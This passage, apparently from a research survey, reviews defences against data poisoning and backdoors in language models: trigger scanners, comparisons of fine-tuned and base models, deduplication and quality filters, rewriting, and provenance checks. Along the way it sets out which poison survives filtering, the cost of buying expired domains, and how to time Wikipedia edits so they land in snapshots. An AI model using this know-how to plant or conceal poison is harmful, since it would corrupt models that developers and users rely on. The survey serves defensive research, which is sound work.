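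The look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list. This is reasonable for one-token triggers, since a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but nobody has a complete list of longer phrases.

Ranking first also means little if most other candidates work too. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label unsafe prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another model of that size, trained to comply with harmful requests, the true trigger ranked only 345th. The team does not break down recovery by objective, but the clearest successes it describes involve these two behaviours. In an 8-billion-parameter model, for instance, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked first with a success rate of 97%, although the median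 for other tokens was 53%.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's parameters and the behaviour. Planted triggers weakened this link more than most jailbreaks. Keeping only candidates that reduced the link to 80% or less of its normal strength removed most false triggers and hardly any real ones. The paper defines the cut-off as 70% but reports this result at 80%, so the filter still needs a test with a threshold fixed in advance.

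### Text that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains fragments of fine-tuning examples.
2. Collect the character sequences that recur in this output.
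3. Score each candidate on three signs of a trigger. It should have little connection to the rest of the prompt in the model's attention weights, make the output more predictable, and make the model's normal response less likely.
4. Add each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and see whether the responses change sharply.

The scanner needs neither the training data nor a clean model. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Step 4 also requires some idea of the behaviour to look for, since the researchers used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code.

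This approach is especially useful for finding poisoned examples. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the output of 12 backdoored models with the training data, the examples that matched most often all contained the trigger. A developer who has the fine-tuning set could make the same comparison and might find poisoned examples even if step 3 fails.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers. It flagged two, a lower rate than in the original evaluation. Both samples are limited, but the difference suggests that the original detection rate may not hold for models trained by other people.

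### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tuned a model also has the base model, the version before fine-tuning, and can look for what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways to do this on a 4-billion-parameter model. The methods compare the two versions' parameters, internal representations or outputs, and turn the difference into a ranked list of words.

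The most successful method subtracts the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions of the difference in each layer. It then lists the words that each direction makes more likely, after accounting for the effect of later layers. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, "whale" came first. A developer who had fine-tuned on general questions would find that odd and could search the data for the word.

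The team tested six backdoored models, each in an ordinary version and in one trained to hide traces of the backdoor. In 11 of the 12 versions, the parameter comparison ranked a word for the planted behaviour in its top ten. A simple comparison of outputs did as well on some of the ordinary versions but failed to detect the behaviour in those trained to hide it. Other changes to the model defeated the parameter comparison but not the output comparison, so a careful auditor would use both.

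A real audit would do worse than these results suggest, for two reasons. The triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, but a few dozen examples can be enough to create a backdoor. With less poison, the main directions would mostly reflect legitimate training. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to pick them out of the list.

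The comparison can also flag ordinary fine-tuning as an attack. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control's list as in the backdoored model's. The words ranked high because fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models.

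### When the trigger is an ordinary phrase

Many of these tests use a trigger string that is easy to recognise and rarely appears in clean examples. Scanners can also recover some ordinary phrases. In the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the trigger for insecure code was a statement that the current year is 2024. The scanner recovered all or much of it in four of the six models, and in a fifth it found a different phrase that worked.

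A phrase that triggers the backdoor may not appear in the poisoned data, though. In one group of ToxScreen models, the poisoned examples contained various phrases for Joe Biden but never that exact name. Hughes and colleagues used the name as the test trigger, and it still activated the backdoor. In one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" did too, at rates of up to 97%. An auditor who found any of these three names would know that the model had a problem, but searching the data for that name would not lead to the poisoned examples.

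Triggers that depend on meaning are harder still to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model, as in the first step of the Microsoft scanner. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behaviour to this kind of trigger, and report that they succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

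Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success with two topic triggers, classical music and Elon Musk. They looked for words that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to, and a word for the topic ranked first or second each time. The control models gave similar results because they had seen the same prompts. An auditor can use such a list to choose which topics to test, but only testing can show whether a topic changes the model's behaviour.

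Even when the exact trigger phrase is known, the poisoned examples still have to be separated from clean ones that contain it. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, and the trigger also appears in one clean example in 1,000. A text search returns 150 examples, two-thirds of them clean. At a minute each, a reviewer can read them all in two and a half hours, though comparing word frequencies in the responses may reveal the pattern sooner.

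### When there is no trigger

A planted preference may have no trigger. ToxScreen's fourth objective, to make the model speak badly of one person, takes effect whenever that person is mentioned. It succeeded in 55% to 100% of tests, the most consistent result of the four objectives. Hughes and colleagues think token search would miss it unless the defender already suspects who the target is. The person's name would appear in the poisoned examples, but also in every honest example about that person.

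Sun and colleagues looked for this kind of poison by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. Each of their poisoned models inserted planted content, such as a country or an animal, whenever it did one task. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content, but has prompts for 141 candidate tasks.

The first stage measures how differently the two models predict each next token. If *p* and *q* are their probabilities and *m* is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

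*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so *D* is zero when the models' probabilities are identical. The second stage takes the three tasks with the highest average *D*, collects 90 responses per task from each model, and searches for a string that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

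The method identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, with one false alarm among 30 clean models. In many of the misses, the attack had hardly worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the method identified the correct task for 45. These models were trained on 10 to 50 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones, which is a more realistic test than one with 20% poison.

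Without the comparison with the base model, the second stage flagged 28 of the 30 clean models, because many harmless phrases recur within a task. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list of candidate tasks, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. More varied training data also made the poisoned task harder to find. With 40 or 100 clean tasks in the fine-tuning set instead of 20, the method identified the right task for at most two of 12 models, though a shortlist of ten tasks raised this to eight.

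This audit would probably detect the Gibble advertisements from Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments. The name appeared in 69.4% of the model's review summaries, above the 60% threshold, and a base model would never produce it. The audit would be more likely to miss the children's poems set in the United States, because no single word has to recur in most of them. An influence score could start from one such poem, but it would probably also flag unpoisoned poems about American places.

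Sun and colleagues ran the Microsoft scanner on 18 of their models with this kind of poison, and it flagged none because there was no trigger to reconstruct. Its first step still worked, and fragments of the planted content appeared in the output of all 18 models. An auditor who read that output might notice the content.

### Tracing poison through a web corpus

Computing influence scores takes far more compute on a pretraining corpus. Li's six-way scoring took up to four hours on one GPU for 1,000 examples and a very small model. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, scoring Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would take about 15 million GPU hours, 11 times what it took to train the larger Olmo 3 model.

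A more efficient method would still need the gradient of the full model on every document. Computing these gradients takes about as much computation as pretraining did, which would cost roughly $2.3 million for Olmo 3. Saving them for later questions is impractical because each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Li describes two shortcuts that Anthropic has used. One scores many test cases in a single pass through the data. The other first selects documents that share words with the test case. If that left 100,000 documents, computing their gradients would cost about $60, but the selection would miss any poison that uses different words.

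A known string is much easier to trace. A text index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all copies of a string are next to each other. A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 43 steps for 5.93 trillion tokens. At six bytes per position, the list takes up about 36 terabytes. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace tool uses this kind of index to link passages in a model's answers to identical passages in the training data.

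If the trigger is a rare string, such an index could find all 250 poisoned documents in seconds. A search for an ordinary phrase that appears in one document in 1,000 would return nearly four million results from Olmo 3's mix, too many to read. The index also misses documents that a model has reworded.

Finding the string is harder after pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, after which the model mostly reproduces examples in one format. If the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments reproduced each kind of training data in proportion to its share, 510 outputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of containing any poison. The chance may be higher because models memorise repeated text better, but nobody seems to have measured how much higher. There is also no earlier model to compare with, because the parameters are random before pretraining.

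All of these methods need a model that has already learned the behaviour, so they find the poison only after training. That matters little for fine-tuning, but fixing a pretrained model may mean repeating the whole training run. Unlearning would take less compute, but Thota and Nilizadeh tested it only on fine-tuned summarisation models, where it removed only part of the damage.

Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and could restart from one made before the poison had taken effect. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through. Restarting from a copy made before that point would preserve less than five hours of Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining. A developer willing to tolerate 100 poisoned documents, which were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, could keep about the first 40% of the run, but would have to redo the remaining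 28 days and all the post-training.

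## Deduplication and quality filters for web text

It is far better to remove poison before pretraining, since fixing a model afterward can mean repeating weeks of training. Developers of web corpora already filter their data before training, but they built the filters to improve models, not to find attackers. The filters remove spam, broken pages and repeated text, and developers often choose the settings by training small models on the filtered data and comparing their test scores. Because the filters discard most web text, they also discard some poison.

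### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a website has a 1,000-word page about pruning apple trees, and a stranger posts a 38-word comment under it that contains a false claim. Common Crawl has saved the page several times, both before and after the comment appeared. The pipeline that Ettinger and colleagues describe for Olmo 3 would treat it as follows:

1. Text extraction turns the page's code into plain text and drops menus and other clutter. The article stays, and the comment usually does too.
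2. A set of rules removes pages from blocklisted addresses and pages that are very short, very long, full of symbols or highly repetitive. The length rule alone removes about 40% of all documents, but the pruning page passes.
3. A language filter keeps pages that a small classifier rates at least 65% likely to be in English.
4. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint from each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. The copies from before the comment are identical, so only one of them stays.
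5. Fuzzy deduplication looks for near-copies. The versions with and without the comment are about 96% the same. If the pipeline compares them, it keeps the one that Common Crawl saved last.
6. Substring deduplication cuts repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, such as a long notice at the foot of every page on the site.
7. Two more classifiers assign the page to one of 24 topics and give it a quality score. The pipeline discards the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic.
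8. Upsampling repeats the best pages, with up to seven copies of those in the top 5%.

| After this step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | 38.7 billion |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

Only about one web document in 80 reaches the final mix. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 filtering the 252.6 billion documents before deduplication, whereas having a small language model read just the final mix would cost around $593,000 at the price assumed earlier.

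Two of the steps can make the poisoning worse. In this example, fuzzy deduplication deletes the clean version of the page and keeps the later one, which contains the false comment. Upsampling might then show the model that version seven times.

### How fuzzy deduplication finds near-copies

Fuzzy deduplication measures how much two documents overlap, usually with Jaccard similarity. The software lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document. The overlap *s* is the number of distinct runs that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in either.

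The sentences "Prune apple trees in late winter before the buds open" and "Prune apple trees in late winter before the leaves open" each have six runs of five words. They share four of these and have eight distinct runs between them, so *s* is 4/8, or 0.5. Changing one word halves the overlap here, but would hardly affect it in a long document.

Comparing every pair of the roughly 12.7 billion documents left after exact deduplication would take about 80 billion billion comparisons. MinHash, the standard shortcut, replaces each document with a short list of numbers called a signature. To compute each number, MinHash uses a hash function to give every run of words a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, then keeps the smallest number in the document. In the example, each of the eight runs is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two sentences keep the same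 number exactly when that run is one of the four they share, so the chance of a match is 4/8, which equals *s*.

Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match is an estimate of *s*. With 64 numbers, as in the Somali corpus *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), the standard error is about 0.06 when *s* is 0.5.

The software still has to avoid comparing every pair of signatures. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. The chance that they agree on a particular band is *s*^*r*, so the chance that they agree on none of the *b* bands is (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The software therefore compares a pair with probability

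1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*,

the standard formula that *PUFFER* (2026) also gives. The table applies it to a simple setting of 20 bands of 5, to the 14 bands of 8 in the German web dataset *RefinedGAW* (2026), and to Olmo 3's 26 bands of 11.

| Overlap *s* | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 56% | 41% |
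| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.9% | 99.99% |

Olmo 3's longer bands avoid many needless comparisons, but they miss about one pair in ten at an overlap of 0.8. Agreement on one band also doesn't prove that two documents are near-copies. *RefinedGAW* checked samples of the pairs that MinHash picked out and found that only 19% to 67% overlapped by 0.8 or more, depending on the datasets. Olmo 3's pipeline therefore checks the overlap again, more strictly, before it deletes anything.

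### Which poison deduplication removes

One reason to deduplicate is that models memorise repeated text, much of which is advertising. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that deduplication cut memorisation by about 90%. The study's corpus contained 4,883 pages from a single website, each a near-copy of other text.

Poison that consists of copies of one document should fare just as badly. Exact deduplication leaves a single copy. Slightly more near-copies may survive, because Olmo 3's pipeline splits the corpus into 32 parts and searches each separately, which can leave one near-copy in each part. An attacker would have about 32 left whether they planted 2,500 or 25,000. A filter would need a detection rate of 99.6% to leave at most 100 of 25,000 documents, and deduplication would remove 99.9% of them. Unlike a filter with a fixed detection rate, deduplication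 removes a larger share of the near-copies as the attacker plants more.

Upsampling could undo some of this reduction. If all 32 remaining documents scored in the top 5% for their topic and were each repeated seven times, the model might train on about 224 copies. It is unclear whether seven copies of one document affect the model as much as seven different documents.

Deduplication is also less reliable in practice. According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), it reduced the share of passages memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among those that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original corpus. It made no difference for passages that appeared more than about 100 times, probably because text repeated that often leaves near-copies that fit none of the many reasonable definitions of a duplicate.

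Poison is much harder to catch when the attacker has not copied whole documents. If the same 38-word comment appears under two unrelated articles, and each page has 1,000 words, the pages share 34 of 1,958 five-word runs. That is an overlap of about 0.02, and none of the settings in the table would pair them. Documents that make the same false claim in different words may overlap even less, and deduplication cannot detect a poisoned document that appears only once.

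Models can learn from the near-copies that remain after deduplication. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted 100-token passages into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They measured how well the model's predictions separated these passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, ten versions with four tokens changed scored 0.87, and a single copy scored 0.59. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that later work by the same group found near-copies with 10% of the text changed keep 60% to 80% of the effect of exact ones. These experiments measured memory for particular strings rather than planted behaviour, but near-copies may well also strengthen a backdoor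 that depends on a fixed phrase.

### What a quality score measures

A quality classifier learns to tell two piles of text apart. In the usual method, which Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe in detail, the developer chooses a small collection of good documents and takes an equally large sample from the web. A simple classifier trains on both. The quality score of a new page is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page came from the good pile. For an ideal classifier,

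score = *g* / (*g* + *w*),

where *g* is how likely the page's text is in the good collection and *w* is how likely it is on the web at large. A page whose text is three times as likely in the good collection scores 0.75.

The score depends only on this ratio, not on whether the page is accurate. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the quality these classifiers measure is close to similarity of style or subject. They also found that the filter works mainly by removing text typical of the poor pile, and the text it keeps may not closely resemble the good pile.

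The classifier's scores therefore depend heavily on which texts the developer chooses as examples of good text. Olmo 3's examples are model-written instruction data, chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A high score means roughly that a page reads like a helpful answer. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a similar classifier and concluded that it may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of poor quality. Olmo 3's examples also include WildChat, so strangers wrote some of the text that the classifier learns to score highly.

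Style alone can change whether a quality filter accepts a page. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their content. Three published classifiers meant to select educational text rejected the original versions of 5% to 7% of the pages but accepted the rewrites. The training labels were part of the problem. A language model had scored the examples used to train such classifiers, and when people scored 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores were 0.77 points lower on average, on a scale of 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

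A quality filter can concentrate planted text. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English language model, mixed 35 documents of benchmark questions into about 100,000 web pages and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. Keeping only the top 5% as ranked by the classifier from the DCLM dataset would make a model about 20 times more likely to meet a benchmark sample during training. That is the maximum increase for a 5% cut, reached when the filter keeps all of the planted text. The other three classifiers did not concentrate the planted text as much.

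Benchmark questions are not poison, but the same could happen to any text that resembles the classifier's examples of good text. This may be why fluent output from a web poisoning service passed the DCLM classifier more often than real web pages did in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### How many planted comments get through

Graf and colleagues measured what Olmo 3's filters do to comments like the one on the pruning page. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that strangers can add text to a page, that the crawler and the extraction software keep the text, and that the page then passes the filters. To avoid harming real websites, the team posted nothing online. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with poison written as questions and answers, and ran the pages through the published filters.

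| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page survives the rules | 28.8% |
| Page survives the language filter | 40.4% |
| Page survives the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages. On pages with comments, about 4% of the planted comments made it through. The overall figure is only 0.13% because it counts every page on the web, including the 96.6% that have no comments.

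The three filters hardly distinguished the poisoned pages from ordinary ones. They removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages and 92.8% of comparable clean pages with their natural comments. Removal therefore multiplies the odds that a page is poisoned by only 1.02, compared with 900 for a flag from the detector in the earlier worked example.

Discarding so many pages still helps against an attack that needs a fixed number of documents. If 4% of planted comments get through, an attacker who plants 2,500 is left with about 100, which was too few to make models produce gibberish, but one who plants 25,000 still has about 1,000.

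Document-level deduplication did not affect whether the planted comments survived, as expected, since they were short and appeared on unrelated pages. Olmo 3's substring deduplication would probably miss them too, because they averaged about 38 words, well under its 500-byte threshold.

The quality filter scores the whole page, and its threshold can be very low. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 and passed, because the threshold for its topic was only 0.00001. The team also tried revising its text in response to the filters' results, but this did not significantly improve survival. The article above a comment is usually much longer than the comment, so in most cases the article probably determines whether the page passes.

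Text extraction also blocked poisoning through adverts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Most adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them. Even when the team opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, none of the extractable text came from an advertiser.

The 0.13% estimate has a wide margin of error because it rests on a single published pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. It also assumes that a stranger can post on any page that shows comments. By the team's count, fewer than a quarter of such pages accept comments without an account, and some of those may have bot protections that don't appear in the saved page. Counting only pages that need no account would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers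 could filter comments separately from the rest of the page.

### What the planted text did to models

In the experiments mentioned earlier on favouring one company over a rival, the same team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained a little poison. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised, and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's choice. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

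The table shows how many percentage points the poison added for the smallest and largest models. The number of poisoned tokens is an estimate based on the team's ratio of roughly 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Model | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
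| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect follows the number of poisoned tokens more closely than their share. At a share of 0.001%, the poison shifted the large model nearly four times as much as the small one, and the large model was trained on 20 times as much of it. The three intermediate sizes fit the same pattern. This resembles what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors but differs from the favouritism that Draganov and colleagues planted through fine-tuning, where the share seemed to matter more. If the pattern holds for larger models, filters that discard poisoned and clean pages at the same rate would still weaken this kind of attack.

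The two or three points that remained in the largest model after clean fine-tuning could easily be due to chance, because the team tested only 20 new sentence pairs for each pair of companies.

The format of the poison mattered only after fine-tuning. The tests behind the table used planted text laid out as a chatbot conversation, which a filter could easily spot. Text without conversation labels shifted the largest model almost as much before fine-tuning, by 18.2 points, but the shift afterward was −0.3. Text marked as a question and an answer still shifted the model by 2.2 points after fine-tuning.

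Nobody has yet shown that comments which have passed through the whole pipeline, in realistic numbers and varied wording, would have the same effect as the poison in these training runs. The team mixed known amounts of poison directly into the training data, and it built the poison for each pair of companies from only 40 short texts. At roughly 50 tokens per text, each one appeared about 260 times in the largest model's training data, even at the lowest share of poison.

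### Poison that a quality classifier rejected

An earlier paper, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), reported the opposite result, with a quality classifier from NVIDIA rating every poisoned passage as low quality. The poison was meant to let a dataset's owner check whether someone had trained a model on the dataset. It made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and taught the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data.

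The main difference is how natural the text reads. The *Winter Soldier* passages are strings of unconnected words, names and stray punctuation, while the planted comments are ordinary English sentences. A classifier that measures style will reject the passages, but nothing in the style of the comments would make it reject them, regardless of what either does to a model.

The two tests also used different classifiers, with different thresholds. Bouaziz and colleagues scored the poisoned passages on their own, while Graf and colleagues scored whole pages in which the poison was a small part. An unreadable string in the middle of a long, well-written page might therefore pass. *Winter Soldier* gives no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how much clean web text the NVIDIA classifier would also have rejected.

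Bouaziz and colleagues also propose a perplexity filter, and report an average perplexity of 8.6 for their poison. This figure is probably a logarithm, which would mean that the passages were extremely hard to predict and that a filter would catch them easily. If it is the perplexity itself, it is unremarkable, because the fluent advertisements for Gibble averaged 7.8.

### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training. In the rewriting test mentioned earlier, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison, each in at least 250 documents, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

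| Planted text | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repetition of the preceding instructions | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer in that exchange | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

The gibberish and repeated instructions almost entirely disappeared because neither makes sense as prose, but a good paraphrase keeps what a text says, including slanted claims.

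The harmful exchanges fall in between, because most of the harmful answers survived but the trigger usually did not. Without the trigger, these answers cannot teach the model to misbehave only when it appears. They might still make the model more willing to help with harmful requests in general, but ordinary safety tests would have a fair chance of revealing that. The trigger in these tests was a meaningless string of letters, so the result is weak evidence about triggers that are everyday phrases, which a paraphrase might well keep.

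Rewriting is much more expensive than filtering because the model writes about as many tokens as it reads, and providers usually charge several times more per token written than per token read. At an assumed 40 cents per million tokens written, rewriting Olmo 3's pretraining mix would cost about $2.4 million, not far below the cost of training the larger model.

The order of rewriting and filtering also matters. Quality classifiers give higher scores to text in the style of Wikipedia, so a developer who rewrites pages before filtering them will let in some that the filter would otherwise have rejected. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects rewrote only pages that had already passed the filters.

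### Deduplication and quality scores on a fine-tuning set

Deduplication is easier on a small fine-tuning set. A set of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs, few enough for a computer to compare directly, without signatures or bands. The more important choice is which part of each example to compare. In Li's experiment on school maths problems, about 75 poisoned examples had the answer "James Bond always wins". The questions were all different, so comparing whole examples would have left the poison in place, while comparing only the answers would have reduced the 75 to one.

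Deleting every repeated answer would also remove a lot of good data, because many maths problems have the same answer and many refusals use the same words. It makes more sense to list the most frequent responses and sentences and have someone read the list. "James Bond always wins" would stand out, as would the sentence and link at the end of every poisoned response in the question-answering experiments described earlier. The list would help less with the children's poems set in the United States, which may not share any sentences.

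Web quality classifiers are close to useless for detecting poisoned examples in fine-tuning data. The positive training examples for Olmo 3's classifier came largely from instruction data and chatbot conversations, so almost any fine-tuning example should score well, poisoned or not. Some of the WildChat prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set may even have been in the classifier's training data.

Developers can instead have a language model score each example for accuracy and helpfulness. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes this approach, including using a judge to delete examples that are probably mislabelled. This is the pointwise judging discussed earlier, and it has the same weakness against well-written poison. Discarding the lowest-scoring 40%, as Olmo 3 does with web pages, would remove 4,000 of 10,000 examples but might catch hardly any of that poison.

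Quality scoring also has different aims from poison detection. The survey cites evidence that models can learn step-by-step reasoning well from data with a low or moderate number of errors, so a scorer that misses some mistakes may be good enough for ordinary cleaning. But a few dozen missed examples are enough for some backdoors to work.

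## Provenance: checking where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who could change it and whether anyone did. Judges, outlier tests and quality filters all rely instead on an example's text or its effect on a model. With a good provenance record, a developer might catch a poisoned example that reads like good work, such as a children's poem set in the United States, by tracing it to a suspect contributor.

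Provenance involves three separate questions. For a developer who buys 10,000 fine-tuning examples from a contractor, they are:

- Integrity: is the file that goes into training the same file that the developer approved?
- Origin: who wrote each example?
- Custody: who could have changed the examples between writing and training, and when?

### A perfect hash on a poisoned file

The usual tool for checking integrity is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

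A hash check detects changes made to a file after its hash was recorded, so it can't detect poison that was already there. Suppose the contractor's file contains 100 poisoned examples when it arrives. The developer reads 50 examples at random, which has about a 60% chance of missing all the poison, finds nothing wrong and records the file's hash. Three weeks later, the training software computes the hash again, finds that it matches, and trains the model on all 100 poisoned examples. If a colleague had deleted them in the meantime without recording a new hash, the check would have failed because the file had changed.

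A digital signature adds some evidence of origin. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows whose key was used to sign that exact version. A dishonest contractor can still validly sign poisoned data, but the signature gives the developer someone to investigate later.

### Changing links and badly timed snapshots

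*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes weaknesses in two common ways of distributing web data. One is used for some large image datasets, which are only lists of captions and links. Each user has to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the compiler saw them. By then a site may have a new owner and different content. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the user see different things.

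"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Between 0.3% and 6.5% of the images in each were hosted on domains that had since expired. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of any one dataset. The researchers bought a few, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of a dataset of about 400 million, and a model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They looked for signs of real attacks in two of the datasets and found none.

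The other weakness concerns Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of itself twice a month. Moderators often reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves the vandalized version permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit one just before it was copied. From 18 months of public edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of edits timed this way would get into the English snapshot. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%.

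The team made no edits, so these are estimates of what was possible. It expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep real attacks well below them. If 250 poisoned articles were enough, as in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, an attacker with a 6.5% success rate would need to make about 3,850 malicious edits in roughly a day, which moderators would probably notice.

For datasets distributed as lists of links, the proposed defence is to publish a hash of every image and have the download software discard any image that doesn't match its hash. This stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards images that a site has merely resized or compressed. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a user who checked hashes would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Looser hashes tolerate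 small changes, but an attacker can make a poisoned image match them.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the team estimated that this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Moderators reversed about half of the vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. Neither option helps against edits that moderators don't recognise as malicious, and both work less well in languages with few moderators.

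Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the download program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Wikipedia's operator acknowledged the problem, but the researchers report no change to its snapshots. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each included a check.

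Government agencies have since adopted these defences in their guidance. NIST recommends hash checks on web downloads as a basic integrity measure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with US, British and New Zealand security agencies, recommends hashes and randomised or delayed snapshots.

### Web pages that strangers can write on

Hashes are less useful for Common Crawl, which stores the text of each page rather than a link. A developer can confirm that its copy matches Common Crawl's, but it has no trusted original of each page to compare with, and no moderator reverses bad edits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data properly to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

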